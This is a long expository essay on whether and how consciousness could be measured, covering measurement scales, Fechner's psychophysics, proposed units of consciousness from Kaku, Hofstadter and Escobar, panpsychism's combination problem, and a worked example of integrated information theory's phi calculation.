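# Units, quantities and scales of consciousness, and the problem of human bias

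## What it would mean to measure consciousness

Most attempts to measure consciousness aim to measure experience, such as the look of a page or the ache of a bad tooth. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. They usually define it as Thomas Nagel did in 1974, when he wrote that a being is conscious if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be that being. Most people think there is something it is like to be a dog and nothing it is like to be a rock. In *The Light & the Room*, the philosopher Andrew Lee lists slugs, fetuses and future artificial intelligences among the open cases.

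Attempts to quantify experience date back to at least 1860, when Gustav Fechner published a method for measuring the intensity of sensations. More recently, some theorists have looked for a smallest unit of consciousness, others have identified consciousness with a physical or informational quantity, and others have ranked animals or patients by how conscious they are. Tests for consciousness are also needed in practice. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that no test exists for many of the populations where one matters most.

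### Experience and its neighbors

The word "consciousness" also covers several things that are easier to observe than experience. One is wakefulness, which people lose in sleep, anesthesia and coma. Wakefulness differs from experience, because a dream feels like something even though the dreamer is asleep.

Access consciousness, a term of the philosopher Ned Block, is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness*, a visual state is conscious in this sense if the creature can make general use of the information in it, whether or not the state feels like anything. Experience and access usually occur together, and philosophers dispute whether one ever occurs without the other. For example, someone may notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. They may have been hearing it all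 along without being able to say so, or they may be reconstructing it afterward.

Self-awareness, which is different again, means being aware that one is aware, or having some concept of oneself. If the term is defined strictly, many animals and even young children lack self-awareness, but that doesn't settle whether a baby's hunger feels like something to the baby.

Talk of "levels of consciousness" can easily confuse how awake and responsive someone is with how much experience they have, or to what degree. A doctor who ranks patients from deep coma to full alertness is mostly ranking behavior, such as whether they open their eyes or answer. A groggy patient is less awake and slower to respond, but the ranking doesn't establish that the patient also has less experience or a lower degree of it.

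Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, warn against confusing a creature's being awake and responsive with a mental state's being conscious. Perceptions and thoughts can occur unconsciously, as in subliminal perception, so on their account a frog might be wide awake without having a single conscious mental state. They also object to how much theory some philosophers build into the phrase "what it is like". Nagel and Block take it to pick out something that no causal or functional account can capture. Including that in the definition would rule out explaining consciousness in other terms from the start, and Rosenthal and Weisberg don't think ordinary usage implies anything so strong. Lee favors a looser gloss, that the lights are on inside, partly because people who expect physics to explain experience and people who don't can both accept it.

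### Four questions inside "how much"

Someone who asks how much consciousness an octopus has may want to know whether it is conscious at all, or how conscious it is compared with a dog or a person. They may instead be asking what its experience is like, for instance whether it feels pain. Or they may be asking how many experiences are occurring in the animal at once, since much of its nervous system is in its arms.

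These come apart. Lee uses mass to separate whether a being is conscious from how conscious it is. Some things have more mass than others, yet nothing has mass only to some extent; a thing has it or it doesn't. Consciousness could work the same way, with a sharp line between the conscious and the rest, and differences of degree among the conscious. It could also be the other way round, with no degrees at all and some borderline cases where there is no fact about whether the lights are on. (Being unsure about a coma patient is something else. There may well be a fact that the doctors cannot reach.)

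Differences in how intense, vivid or complex experiences are don't by themselves show differences in degree of consciousness. Trees can be more or less tall, old or leafy, but that doesn't make one more of a tree than another. Someone in severe pain has a more intense experience than someone in mild pain, but whether they are more conscious is a separate question. In Lee's metaphor, the light stands for whatever makes a being feel some way at all, and the lit room for the way it feels. We can ask whether the light is brighter in some creatures, but it is much harder to say what would make one whole room "greater" than another. Some researchers doubt that "more conscious than" means anything when applied to experience. Lee and Mankowitz try to answer this doubt in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*.

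Counting experiences is different from grading them. Two people watching a film have two experiences of it, and neither person is more conscious because of the other. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number of conscious subjects need not be a determinate whole number.

### What a number can mean

We can answer these questions with a number only if its scale has the right structure. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard classification of scales.

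| Scale | Example | What the numbers permit |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Sorting and telling apart |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals, from 1 to 10 | Ranking |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Comparing differences |
| Ratio | Length in meters | Saying "twice as much" |

Each kind of scale permits everything that the kinds above it permit. Stevens distinguishes them by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they carry. Two footballers can swap shirt numbers before the season, and the numbers will still identify them. On the hardness scale, one could square every number, so that 9 becomes 81 and 10 becomes 100, and still preserve the order. But equal gaps between numbers would become unequal, so it is meaningless to say that the step from 8 to 9 equals the step from 9 to 10.

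Values on an interval scale can be converted only by a formula of the form *x′ = ax + b*, with *a* positive. For example, Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Equal differences stay equal, but ratios are not preserved. Sixty is twice thirty, but 60°C and 30°C are 140°F and 86°F. Values on a ratio scale can only be multiplied by a positive constant, *x′ = ax*, as in converting inches to centimeters, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimeters. A ratio scale has a true zero, which represents none of the quantity being measured.

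Counting also gives a ratio scale, whose unit is one of whatever is being counted, such as one egg. The number of experiences would be measured on this kind of scale, if experiences can be counted at all. How conscious a being is might allow only a ranking, or only a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked. For example, a suitcase that is longer and wider than another is bigger in both respects, but if it is longer and narrower, we may be unable to say which is bigger until we decide how much length and width each matter.

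Working scientists apply these rules less strictly than the table suggests. They routinely average ordinal scores, and Stevens himself conceded that this often leads to fruitful results. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* goes further and argues that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse to guide measurement well. But nobody in this dispute thinks that a ranking alone justifies saying "twice as much".

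Ranking requires only a way to tell which of two things is greater, but a unit requires a way to show that one step is the same size as another. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, describes measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit, a ratio that exists only if the attribute has the right structure. We can show that length has this structure by laying equal rods end to end until they match a plank, then counting them. Weights can similarly be combined on one pan of a balance. Sensations can't be combined in these ways, and the physicist Norman Campbell concluded that psychologists had shown only how to put them in order.

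In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members argued for seven years without agreeing. Their test case was the sone scale, which assigns numbers to how loud a tone seems. One member held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations means. Stevens, who had helped devise the scale, replied that a unit can be established without addition. His listeners had judged the loudness ratios between pairs of tones, and he thought those judgments were enough to make the sone scale a ratio scale.

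Later theorists drew on both sides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, they kept Campbell's demand that numbers mirror real relations among the things measured, but dropped his requirement that those things be laid end to end. In conjoint measurement, researchers observe how two attributes jointly produce a third, as temperature and pressure determine the volume of a gas. If the order of the volumes follows certain patterns, that is enough to put both temperature and pressure on scales with equal steps.

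A unit of consciousness would need some operation that makes it meaningful to say that the step from a bee to a mouse equals the step from a mouse to a dog. That operation would not have to be adding consciousness to consciousness. The sone scale would not provide the operation needed even if Stevens was right, because loudness is a feature of an experience and not a degree of being conscious.

### Defining, measuring and indicating

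It took chemistry to establish that water is H₂O, but people had measured water for thousands of years without knowing what it was made of. A kitchen jug measures how much water there is. Blue cobalt chloride paper turns pink when it gets wet, which is evidence of water but doesn't show the amount.

Proposals about consciousness can be of any of these kinds, and they are easy to confuse because many of them produce numbers. Integrated information theory, which identifies the amount of consciousness with a quantity written Φ, is a claim about what consciousness is. The command-following test yields an indicator, which is observable evidence of consciousness but not consciousness itself or an amount of it. An experimenter asks an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and compares the patient's brain activity with that of healthy people. A match is strong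 evidence that the patient is conscious, but a patient who fails the test may also be conscious and may not have heard the question.

A number can also be an indicator. The perturbational complexity index, for example, measures the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, and a higher value might be better evidence of consciousness without meaning that there is more of it. Bayne and colleagues insist that detecting any capacity is only a means of detecting experience. Bayne's ideal, in the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can we measure consciousness*, is something like a thermometer that one could point at any substance.

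Defining consciousness by a test would make that test reliable by definition. If "conscious" meant "passes the command-following test", no conscious patient could ever fail it, but the families worry that some do. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a similar approach for all of science in 1927, arguing that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations for applying it. A less serious consequence of this view is that length measured by ruler and length measured by timing light pulses are, strictly, two different quantities.

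### The trouble with checking

People normally come to trust a new instrument when its readings agree with something they already know. Each person directly observes only their own consciousness, and learns about others' through what they say and do. Gamez (2018), in *Human and Machine Consciousness*, notes that indirect measurement is ordinary in science. Physicists, for example, see the trail of bubbles a particle leaves in a chamber, not the particle itself. But physics has theories that connect the trail to the particle. Scientists can check whether a person's reports of experience are consistent with one another, but they have no independent way to check the reports against the experience.

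Words alone also don't settle whether something is conscious or what its experience is like. Gamez gives a thirteen-line program that outputs "Yes" when someone types "Are you conscious?" Two people could both call a poppy red while having quite different color experiences.

Gamez makes three assumptions that nobody can prove. He assumes that normally functioning adult human brains are conscious at least some of the time, that people's reports vary with their experience during experiments, and that all of that experience can be reported. He calls such a brain a platinum standard, after the platinum-iridium bar that once defined the meter. Nobody could discover that the bar was too short, because a meter was defined as its length. Gamez acknowledges that his assumptions limit the science to consciousness in human brains. If consciousness depends on physical conditions that never occur in them,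 experiments on people will not reveal this.

Reports complicate measurement in humans as well. When someone describes what they see, some of their brain activity belongs to the experience and some to the processes that make the description possible. Block (2007), in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, considers a seemingly straightforward way to separate the two: start with people who are completely confident about their experience and whom nobody has reason to doubt, find the kind of brain process at work, then look for it where report is impossible. But the processes that make report possible are also present in all the clear cases.

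Tests for consciousness are harder to check outside adult humans. If a test finds consciousness in an unresponsive patient, the patient's later recovery can count in the test's favor. Bayne and colleagues find it much less clear what would count as similar evidence for an infant, an animal or an AI system. They add that a test with few false positives in humans may have many in nonhumans. They compare building a full account of consciousness from humans alone to working out the chemical elements from copper alone.

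Starting from humans is probably unavoidable, and it isn't a mistake in itself. A criterion is anthropocentric when it treats a human feature as the standard without showing that consciousness requires that feature. A crude example is a test that requires a spoken answer, which every dog would fail. Slides hosted by the National Academies describe anthropocentrism as the danger of denying consciousness because of a superficial difference from humans. They discuss it alongside anthropomorphism, the danger of attributing consciousness because of a superficial similarity.

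Theorists hold five main positions on what a measure of consciousness would measure. Some think consciousness is made of small units, so measuring it means counting them. Others think it is a single quantity, as in integrated information theory, and that a good enough theory could in principle calculate it for any system. Many philosophers and scientists offer no unit but accept that some beings are more conscious than others, and Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* argues that most theories of consciousness imply this. Others think conscious beings differ along several dimensions that can't be combined into a single scale. A fifth group counts how many separate experiences exist, rather than measuring how conscious each being is.

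## Consciousness as a sum of small units

Scientists have often explained complicated things by finding their parts. About a hundred chemical elements account for millions of substances, and cells build a huge variety of proteins from the same twenty amino acids. Some theorists expect to explain consciousness this way too. If every experience consisted of small pieces of one kind, we could count them, and the claim that a dog is a hundred times as conscious as a bee would be meaningful.

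Experience also seems to have parts. Someone at breakfast may taste coffee, hear a radio and feel the chair at once, and when the radio stops, the coffee tastes much the same. It is natural to think that the whole experience is a collection of smaller ones, which divide further until we reach indivisible pieces.

### Fechner's unit of sensation

Fechner's unit of sensation was the just noticeable difference. When someone holds a weight and an experimenter adds to it a little at a time, the just noticeable difference is the smallest addition the person can feel. Fechner treated the strength of a sensation as the number of these steps between it and no sensation at all.

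Climbing from nothing one step at a time would be tedious, but Fechner had a shortcut. The physiologist Ernst Weber had found that the smallest noticeable addition is a roughly constant fraction of the weight already there. If *R* is the strength of the stimulus and *ΔR* is the smallest increase that a person notices, Weber's law is

*ΔR / R = k*

with *k* the same for light and heavy weights. Suppose *k* is 2 percent. A person who starts with 100 grams notices a change at 102 grams, then at 104.04, then at about 106.12. The weight grows like money at compound interest, so after *n* steps it is 100 × 1.02ⁿ. To find how many steps it takes to reach 200 grams, we set that equal to 200 and solve:

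*n* = log 2 / log 1.02 ≈ 35

Going from 200 to 400 grams takes another 35 steps, though it adds twice as much weight. Adding only 100 grams to the 200 gives about 20 steps.

The same reasoning works for any stimulus that obeys Weber's law. If *R₀* is the strength at which sensation begins, the number of steps up to *R* is

*S* = log(*R / R₀*) / log(1 + *k*)

The denominator of this fraction is a constant, so the sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, which is Fechner's law. Each time the stimulus doubles, the sensation increases by the same amount.

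Weber's law concerns only which differences people notice. Fechner's law follows from it only if all just noticeable differences are also equally large changes in sensation. But the step from 200 to 204 grams may be a bigger change in sensation than the step from 100 to 102, and just as hard to notice because the sensation was stronger to begin with. If each noticeable step adds 2 percent to the sensation, as it does to the weight, 35 steps double the sensation, whereas on Fechner's assumption they add 35 units however strong the sensation already was. Weber's results fit either account. In 1957 Stevens used people's direct judgments of intensity to argue against Fechner's logarithmic law and for a power law, in which equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations.

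The fraction isn't constant either. Experiments with lifted weights in Ewald Hering's laboratory gave 1/21 at 250 grams, 1/114 at 2,500 grams and 1/98 at 2,750 grams. An experimenter could still count the steps one by one, without the formula. But people notice a very small difference at one moment and miss it the next, so the experimenter has to average many trials and decide how often a person must notice a difference for it to qualify as a step. A stricter standard gives larger steps, and so fewer units in the same sensation.

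A larger difficulty for a unit of consciousness is that each sense has its own unit. Fechner's method doesn't show that one step of heaviness equals one step of brightness, so we can't add them to get a total for the person. Even a total would measure the strength of the sensations, not how conscious the person is.

### Whether strong sensations contain weak ones

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), rejected the idea that sensations are sums of units. He pointed out that scarlet doesn't feel like pink with more pink added, and that the glare of an electric arc doesn't seem to contain candlelight. When people call one light twice as bright as another, he thought, they are comparing distances between sensations, and they mean that the two lights seem about as far apart as the dimmer one is from the bottom of the scale. He added that Fechner's experiments record judgments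 that a sensation has grown, and that a judgment about a large difference isn't itself larger than a judgment about a small one.

Defenders of psychological measurement can accept much of this. Speed has units, even though a car going 60 miles an hour doesn't contain a car going 30. James allowed that people can compare the gaps between sensations, and when experimenters asked people to pick the gray halfway between a darker and a lighter one, the people largely agreed. In the twentieth century L. L. Thurstone calculated the distances between sensations from people's mistakes in comparing them. The more often people disagreed about which of two weights was heavier, the closer together he placed the two sensations. This gives a scale with equal steps if the mistakes follow the statistical pattern he assumed.

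But different methods don't always produce the same steps. Joseph Delboeuf found that people judged a light to be halfway between two others when its strength was the geometric mean of theirs, as Fechner's law predicts. For lights of strength 100 and 400, the geometric mean is 200. When Julius Merkel repeated the work, the strength of the halfway light was far from both the geometric mean and the ordinary average.

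Even if the defenders are right, they haven't shown that experiences are made up of small units. A meter is a unit of length because we can express other lengths in it, but a plank doesn't consist of meters in the way that a dozen eggs consists of eggs. James objects to the idea that experiences consist of units in this second sense. Thurstone's and Stevens's scales need only units like the meter, and such scales could exist even if no experience has parts.

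### Kaku's feedback loops

The physicist Michio Kaku has proposed a unit for consciousness as a whole. He defines consciousness as the sum of the feedback loops needed to create a model of oneself in space, in society and in time, and counts each loop as one unit. A thermostat measures the temperature and responds to it, so it has one unit. A plant regulates temperature and humidity, responds to gravity and detects when to sprout, and Kaku gives it "maybe five" units. An alligator has several hundred loops for dealing with space.

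In another talk, Kaku gave a flower about ten units. The difference wouldn't matter much if one figure were a miscount, but he gives no rule for checking either count. A thermostat that also controls humidity might have two loops, or one loop with two inputs. Every living cell regulates much of its own chemistry by feedback, so a biologist who counted every loop in a plant would get far more than ten. Kaku could exclude loops that don't contribute to a model of oneself, but a thermostat has no such model, so it would get zero units.

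Kaku also sorts beings into levels. In Nautilus' *Michio Kaku Explains Consciousness for You*, he says that physicists like to rank things numerically and that he wanted a definition that would let him rank consciousness. Plants are at Level 0. Reptiles are at Level I because they model their position in space, and he put the robots of the time there too. Wolves, monkeys and other social animals are at Level II because they also track their relations with one another. Humans alone are at Level III, because we simulate the future. This choice of standard may reflect human bias.

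The levels make the units harder to interpret. In his book *The Future of the Mind*, Kaku imagines a wolf in a group of ten, with fifteen possible responses to each animal, and multiplies the numbers to give the wolf a score of Level II:150. The 150 is a count of combinations of animals and responses, not of loops in the wolf. The wolf has fewer units than the several hundred he gives an alligator, yet it ranks higher because its level is higher. So units from different levels don't add up to a single total, and Kaku doesn't say how many spatial units are worth one social unit. His scale ranks animals at different levels but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

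### Hofstadter's hunekers

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested, not very seriously, a unit of soul called the huneker. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* recounts that he named it after James Huneker, a music critic who warned "small-souled men" not to attempt a certain Chopin étude. On his scale, an average human has 100 hunekers, a mosquito has a tiny fraction of one, and Mahatma Gandhi might have had 200.

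Hofstadter defined the unit by stipulation, as scientists once defined the meter, which is fine in itself. But people could compare a plank with the standard meter bar or a copy of it, and we have no similar way to compare a mosquito's consciousness with an average human's. His figure for Gandhi expresses admiration, and we can't tell whether 150 would have been more accurate.

The huneker and Kaku's unit also apply to different things. According to Science News' *Self as Symbol*, Hofstadter thinks that consciousness takes more than an ordinary feedback loop, such as the one that makes a microphone screech too close to a loudspeaker. It takes a "strange loop", which can recognize patterns, give them meanings, and form a symbol for the system itself. A thermostat has one full unit on Kaku's scale and presumably no hunekers. Hofstadter holds that explaining the self this way explains consciousness.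 Blackmore, in *What Am I?*, finds that the strange loop makes sense of moments of self-awareness, but asks about the rest of the time. Someone absorbed in a film may not think about themselves for an hour, yet most people would say they were conscious throughout.

### Escobar's bits of awareness

Escobar (2013), in *Quantized visual awareness*, proposes that visual awareness comes in bits. Matter comes in atoms, life in cells and light in photons, and he sees no reason why visual awareness should be an exception. In his account, each bit is produced by a circuit of hundreds to thousands of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The circuit's wiring pattern determines whether the bit is one of blue, red, motion, depth or the tilt of an edge.

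In The Conversation, Escobar compares the bits to pixels, which are too small for us to notice individually. Three kinds of color bit might be enough to produce every color we see, as three colors are on a screen. Changing the proportions of red, green and blue bits would change the hue, and adding equal numbers of all three would make the color lighter. The number of neurons per bit is a rough estimate based on the size of a column of cells in V1. A column with Escobar's dimensions would hold 25,000 of his cube-shaped neurons if they filled it completely.

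Escobar's evidence is suggestive at best. One stroke patient with an intact V1 could draw St. Paul's Cathedral without understanding what he had drawn. Escobar takes this to be awareness of local features that the brain has failed to put together, but the patient may have seen the whole drawing and not recognized it. Experiments on monkeys also seem to count against Escobar's view. When researchers show each eye a different picture, the monkey sees first one and then the other. About 90 percent of cells in one higher visual area change their activity with the switch, but fewer than 20 percent do in V1 and its neighbor V2. Escobar replies that V1 is like a painter's palette, which stays the same while the painter moves between two canvases. On his account, V1 holds the bits for both pictures all along, and higher areas select which ones to use.

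That reply requires bits of awareness that the monkey isn't aware of. Escobar accepts this, writing that individual bits do not amount to phenomenal consciousness, which arises only when the brain has bound together a threshold number of them. But then the bits aren't units of phenomenal consciousness. If the threshold were a thousand, 999 bits would produce none, so it is hard to see how each of the thousand could contribute a thousandth of it.

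Unlike Kaku and Hofstadter, Escobar proposes tests. Anatomists could look for a limited set of wiring patterns that recur across V1, then check whether each responds to a particular color. Researchers could also use magnetic pulses to disrupt or activate particular circuits, though Escobar acknowledges that circuits of this size are currently too large for electrodes and too small for brain scanners to pick out. He especially wants to know whether activating "red" and "green" circuits together makes someone see yellow.

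James had asked a similar question more than a century earlier. If feelings can mix, he wrote, why can't we take a feeling of green and a feeling of red and make yellow out of them? Escobar's experiment wouldn't settle their disagreement, because if the person saw yellow, James could say that two brain processes had combined to cause one new feeling. To support Escobar, the experiment would have to show that small experiences of red and green were still present in the yellow one.

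Other researchers have proposed larger pieces. The neuroscientists Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels found that people perceive the color, orientation and motion of the same object 30 to 40 milliseconds apart. They concluded that each attribute has its own "microconsciousness". These delays may be evidence that visual experience has components, but they don't provide a unit, since nobody has shown that a microconsciousness of color is the same size as one of motion.

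### Experiences inside experiences

Escobar, Zeki and Bartels are all atomists about experience, which means they think a person's total experience consists of smaller experiences. Holists deny this. They can agree that the breakfast experience includes coffee, a radio and a chair, but they regard these as aspects of one experience. In their view, when the radio goes off, one whole experience is replaced by another that resembles it. Both views fit what we notice at breakfast, so the argument between them has to rest on something else.

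Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher, thought that musical sound showed atomism to be true. People hear taps separately up to about sixteen a second. When the taps come faster, they hear a continuous tone, which rises in pitch as the rate increases. Spencer inferred that the tone is a compound of many tiny feelings, one for each tap. He suggested that colors, tastes and smells are compounds of the same element, which he called the "ultimate unit of consciousness" and compared to the jolt we feel at a sudden bang.

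James agreed that many taps become one tone but asked where this happens. A frog's muscle twitches at each of a few electric shocks but stays contracted under a rapid series. Rapid taps might likewise produce a single slow process in the brain, which then produces a single feeling. On that account, the tiny feelings never existed. James had no direct evidence that the fusion occurs in the nerves, and Spencer had none that it occurs in the mind.

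Gottfried Leibniz had argued earlier that when we hear the roar of the sea, we must perceive each wave slightly, because a hundred thousand nothings can't add up to something. James answered that if a pound weight is just enough to tip a balance, one ounce doesn't move it at all, rather than tipping it a sixteenth as far. Likewise, a single wave may affect the nerves without causing any experience.

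James's main argument against atomism is that small feelings couldn't combine even if they existed. Each of a hundred feelings would stay the same however closely they were packed together. If an experience of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the others. He also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However close together they stand, and however hard each man thinks of his word, there is no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

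An atomist can reply that the men aren't connected the way parts of a brain are. That seems right, but connecting them doesn't obviously help. If they tell one another their words, each man comes to know the sentence, and the result is twelve separate thoughts of it. The atomist still has to say which connections turn many experiences into one.

James thought psychologists had been misled by starting from simple sensations and building upward. "No one ever had a simple sensation by itself," he wrote. He held that we begin with a mass of objects and relations, and pick out simple sensations by attending closely. This undermines simple sensations as the obvious starting point, but it doesn't refute atomism, because a thing can have parts that are never found alone, as quarks are not. But if holism is true, we can't measure how much consciousness there is by counting the parts of an experience.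 A person listening to an orchestra and a person staring at a blank wall would each have one experience, however much richer the first is.

### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Some atomists think that the smallest experiences are much smaller than Escobar's and belong to the basic constituents of matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* defines panpsychism as the view that mentality is fundamental and exists throughout the natural world. Atomist panpsychists think that electrons and quarks have extremely simple experiences, which make up ours.

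The case for this view in Goff's *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem* starts from the fact that physics describes only what particles are disposed to do. An electron's mass makes it resist acceleration, for example, and its charge makes it repel other electrons. Physics doesn't describe what an electron is like in itself, apart from these dispositions. Panpsychists suggest that the answer is experience, the one thing whose nature they think we know from the inside. They then don't have to explain how experience arose from matter that had none. James rejected the theory but understood this appeal. He thought that if consciousness first appeared at some point in evolution, there was a break in nature at that point, however small the first consciousness was.

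Even if panpsychism is true, we can't work out how conscious something is by counting its particles. A brain and a rock of the same weight contain roughly the same number of electrons. If consciousness were the sum of the electrons' experiences, the rock would have about as much of it as the brain. Most panpsychists don't think a rock has an experience of its own. So the difference must come from how the brain's particles combine.

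The main difficulty for panpsychism is explaining how tiny minds combine. PhilPapers' *The combination problem for panpsychism* describes this as the problem of how fundamental conscious minds come to compose or give rise to a further mind, especially one like ours. James's hundred feelings raise the same problem. It matters because panpsychists claim to avoid a gap between matter and mind, but if they can't explain how tiny minds become a human one, they leave a gap between those minds and ours.

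Goff replies in that paper that a special relation, phenomenal bonding, unites small subjects into a larger one. This names the missing connection, but he still has to say what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* gives a reason to doubt that this relation could be a matter of where the particles are or what they do. We can apparently imagine particles that have all their tiny experiences and are arranged just as in a human body, without there being anything it is like to be the whole.

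*The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* proposes that small conscious things combine into larger ones when they share a physical resonance, roughly as clocks on the same wall can synchronize. Scientists can look for resonance, unlike bonding in general, and the paper acknowledges that the theory needs substantial evidence. But we can also imagine resonating particles that don't form a larger subject. Whether this counts against the proposal depends on how much we trust imagination here. Panpsychists who rely on imagination to argue that physics leaves experience out can't easily dismiss it when it raises a problem for their own view.

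Roelofs (2020) describes a similar dilemma for panpsychists. If our experience consists of countless tiny experiences, it is odd that it doesn't seem that way to us. Panpsychists could answer that experience isn't always what it seems, but physicalists could then say the same about the impression that experience is more than brain activity. If having an experience does reveal its true nature, we should be able to notice the tiny experiences by introspection, and we can't.

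Other panpsychists revise the assumptions that lead to the problem. Sam Coleman's *Mental Chemistry* separates several difficulties that go by the same name, argues that some of them needn't worry panpsychists, and rejects disputable assumptions behind the rest. Goff's later paper *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness* proposes that the existence of a new subject is a further fact, which doesn't follow from more basic facts, while the character of its experience does. Goff thereby concedes a good deal to James, whose hundred-and-first feeling was also something new. This may still be a good theory of consciousness, but it doesn't let us work out how many subjects there are by adding up smaller ones.

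### What a unit of consciousness would need

A unit is usable only if two people following the same rule can reach the same count. Fechner had such a rule, at least for a single sense and once experimenters had agreed on what counted as noticing. Escobar might get one if his circuits turn out to have clear boundaries and fall into a small number of types. To have one, Kaku would need to say where one feedback loop ends and the next begins.

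There must also be a reason to think that the units add up. A warehouse with a thousand thermostats has more feedback loops than Kaku counts in an alligator, but few people would conclude that the warehouse is more conscious. The obvious explanation is that the alligator's loops work together and the thermostats don't. If that matters, a simple sum can't measure the amount of consciousness, because the amount also depends on how the parts are connected.

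It is hardest to give a reason to think that the unit is a unit of experience. In Cosmos' *The mind of Michio Kaku*, an interviewer trained in philosophy objects that Kaku's theory is one of cognition: it describes how brains process information and produce behavior, but not what any of it feels like. Kaku expects the question to fade, as the question of what life is did when biologists found many gradations between living and nonliving things. He says a robot will one day understand red far better than we do and will conclude that humans don't understand it.

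The comparison with life is the best part of this reply, but it assumes the point in dispute. Biologists could stop worrying about what life is because once they had explained how living things grow, reproduce and use energy, there was little else to explain. Most people think an explanation of seeing red also has to cover what red looks like. Kaku's robot might know everything about the spectrum and recite all the poetry about sunsets, but counting its feedback loops wouldn't tell us whether red looks to it much as it does to us or whether nothing looks red to it at all.

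## Consciousness as an amount of integrated information

Kaku's count of feedback loops leaves out how the loops are connected. Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most detailed attempt to account for these connections. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. They identify the amount of consciousness in a system with a quantity called Φ (phi), which depends on how much the system's parts affect one another as a whole. Φ has a formula, so in principle we could calculate how conscious a bee is from a complete description of how the parts of its nervous system interact.

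### From features of experience to physical requirements

IIT's supporters start from experience and look for features that every conceivable experience has, whereas most scientists who study consciousness start from the brain and look for activity that accompanies experience. The preprint *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) begins with the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without experiencing the doubt. It then adds five features, which it calls axioms, and turns each one into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience.

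| Axiom | Every experience | So the physical system must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | affect itself |
| Information | is this experience and no other | have a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | is a single whole | lose something if it is cut into parts |
| Exclusion | has definite borders | consist of a definite set of units |
| Composition | has a structure | contain groups of units with causes and effects of their own |

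Someone who wakes up in a white bedroom sees the left and right sides of the room in a single experience. The experience includes what is in front of them but not the wall behind their head. It also has a structure, in which their body is on the bed and the bed is in the room. Albantakis and colleagues don't count space, time or a sense of self among the axioms, because we can conceive of experiences that lack them. They think people have such experiences in dreams, in meditation and on drugs.

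The axioms don't logically imply the physical requirements. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an inference to a good explanation, so a critic can accept that every experience is a whole and still doubt that cutting a system into parts is the right way to measure that wholeness. The exclusion axiom is also less obvious than the others. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, find it reasonable but point out that introspection doesn't establish it. The person in the bedroom can't tell whether some part of their brain is having a smaller experience of its own.

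### A loop of two units

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* was published in 2023. A very small system is enough to show each step of the theory's calculation. Suppose two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and at every tick of a clock each copies the other's last state.

| A and B now | A and B next |
|---|---|
| off, off | off, off |
| off, on | on, off |
| on, off | off, on |
| on, on | on, on |

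The calculation starts from a table like this one. For unreliable units, the table would list the probability of each next state. To fill it in, a researcher has to put the system into every possible state and record what follows, because the system may never enter some states by itself.

The second step is to find how much information the current state carries about its effect. If A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. Without knowing the current state, we would give each of the four possible next states a probability of ¼. If *p* is the probability of a next state given the current one, and *q* is its average probability over all current states, the intrinsic information is

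*ii = p × log₂(p / q)*

Here that is 1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2 intrinsic bits, or ibits. If several next states are possible, IIT uses the one with the highest value. The same kind of calculation for the previous state, which must also have been A off and B on, gives another 2 ibits.

The logarithm in this formula is a standard measure of information, and the *p* in front of it lowers the result when the units are unreliable. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four reliable units, whose state carries 4 ibits about its effect. When one unit goes into the expected state only 60 percent of the time, the figure falls to 1.95 ibits.

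The third step is to cut the system and see how much of this information disappears. Cutting the connection from B to A means that A receives random noise instead of B's state. A is then right only half the time, so the probability of the expected next state falls from 1 to ½. The loss has the same form as before, with the probability after the cut in place of *q*:

*φ = p × log₂(p / p after the cut)*

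This gives 1 ibit. Cutting both connections reduces the probability to ¼ and costs 2 ibits.

IIT uses the cut that makes the least difference, since a system is only as unified as its weakest link. But a cut through more connections will usually destroy more information, so IIT divides each loss by the number of connections that could run across the cut. For A and B this gives 1 / 1 and 2 / 2. When there is a tie, the rule is to take the cut with the larger total loss, which here gives 2 ibits for effects and 2 for causes. The system's integrated information, written φₛ and called "small phi", is the smaller of these two values, so here it is 2 ibits.

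The fourth step is to compare the set's φₛ with the φₛ of every other set of units that overlaps with it. Neither A nor B affects itself, so each has a φₛ of zero alone, and the pair has the highest value. The set with the highest φₛ is called a complex, and according to IIT only complexes are conscious. When Marshall and colleagues ran this step on a network of eight units, the network split into complexes of five units, two units and one unit. Many other sets in that network had some integrated information, but each overlapped with a set that had more.

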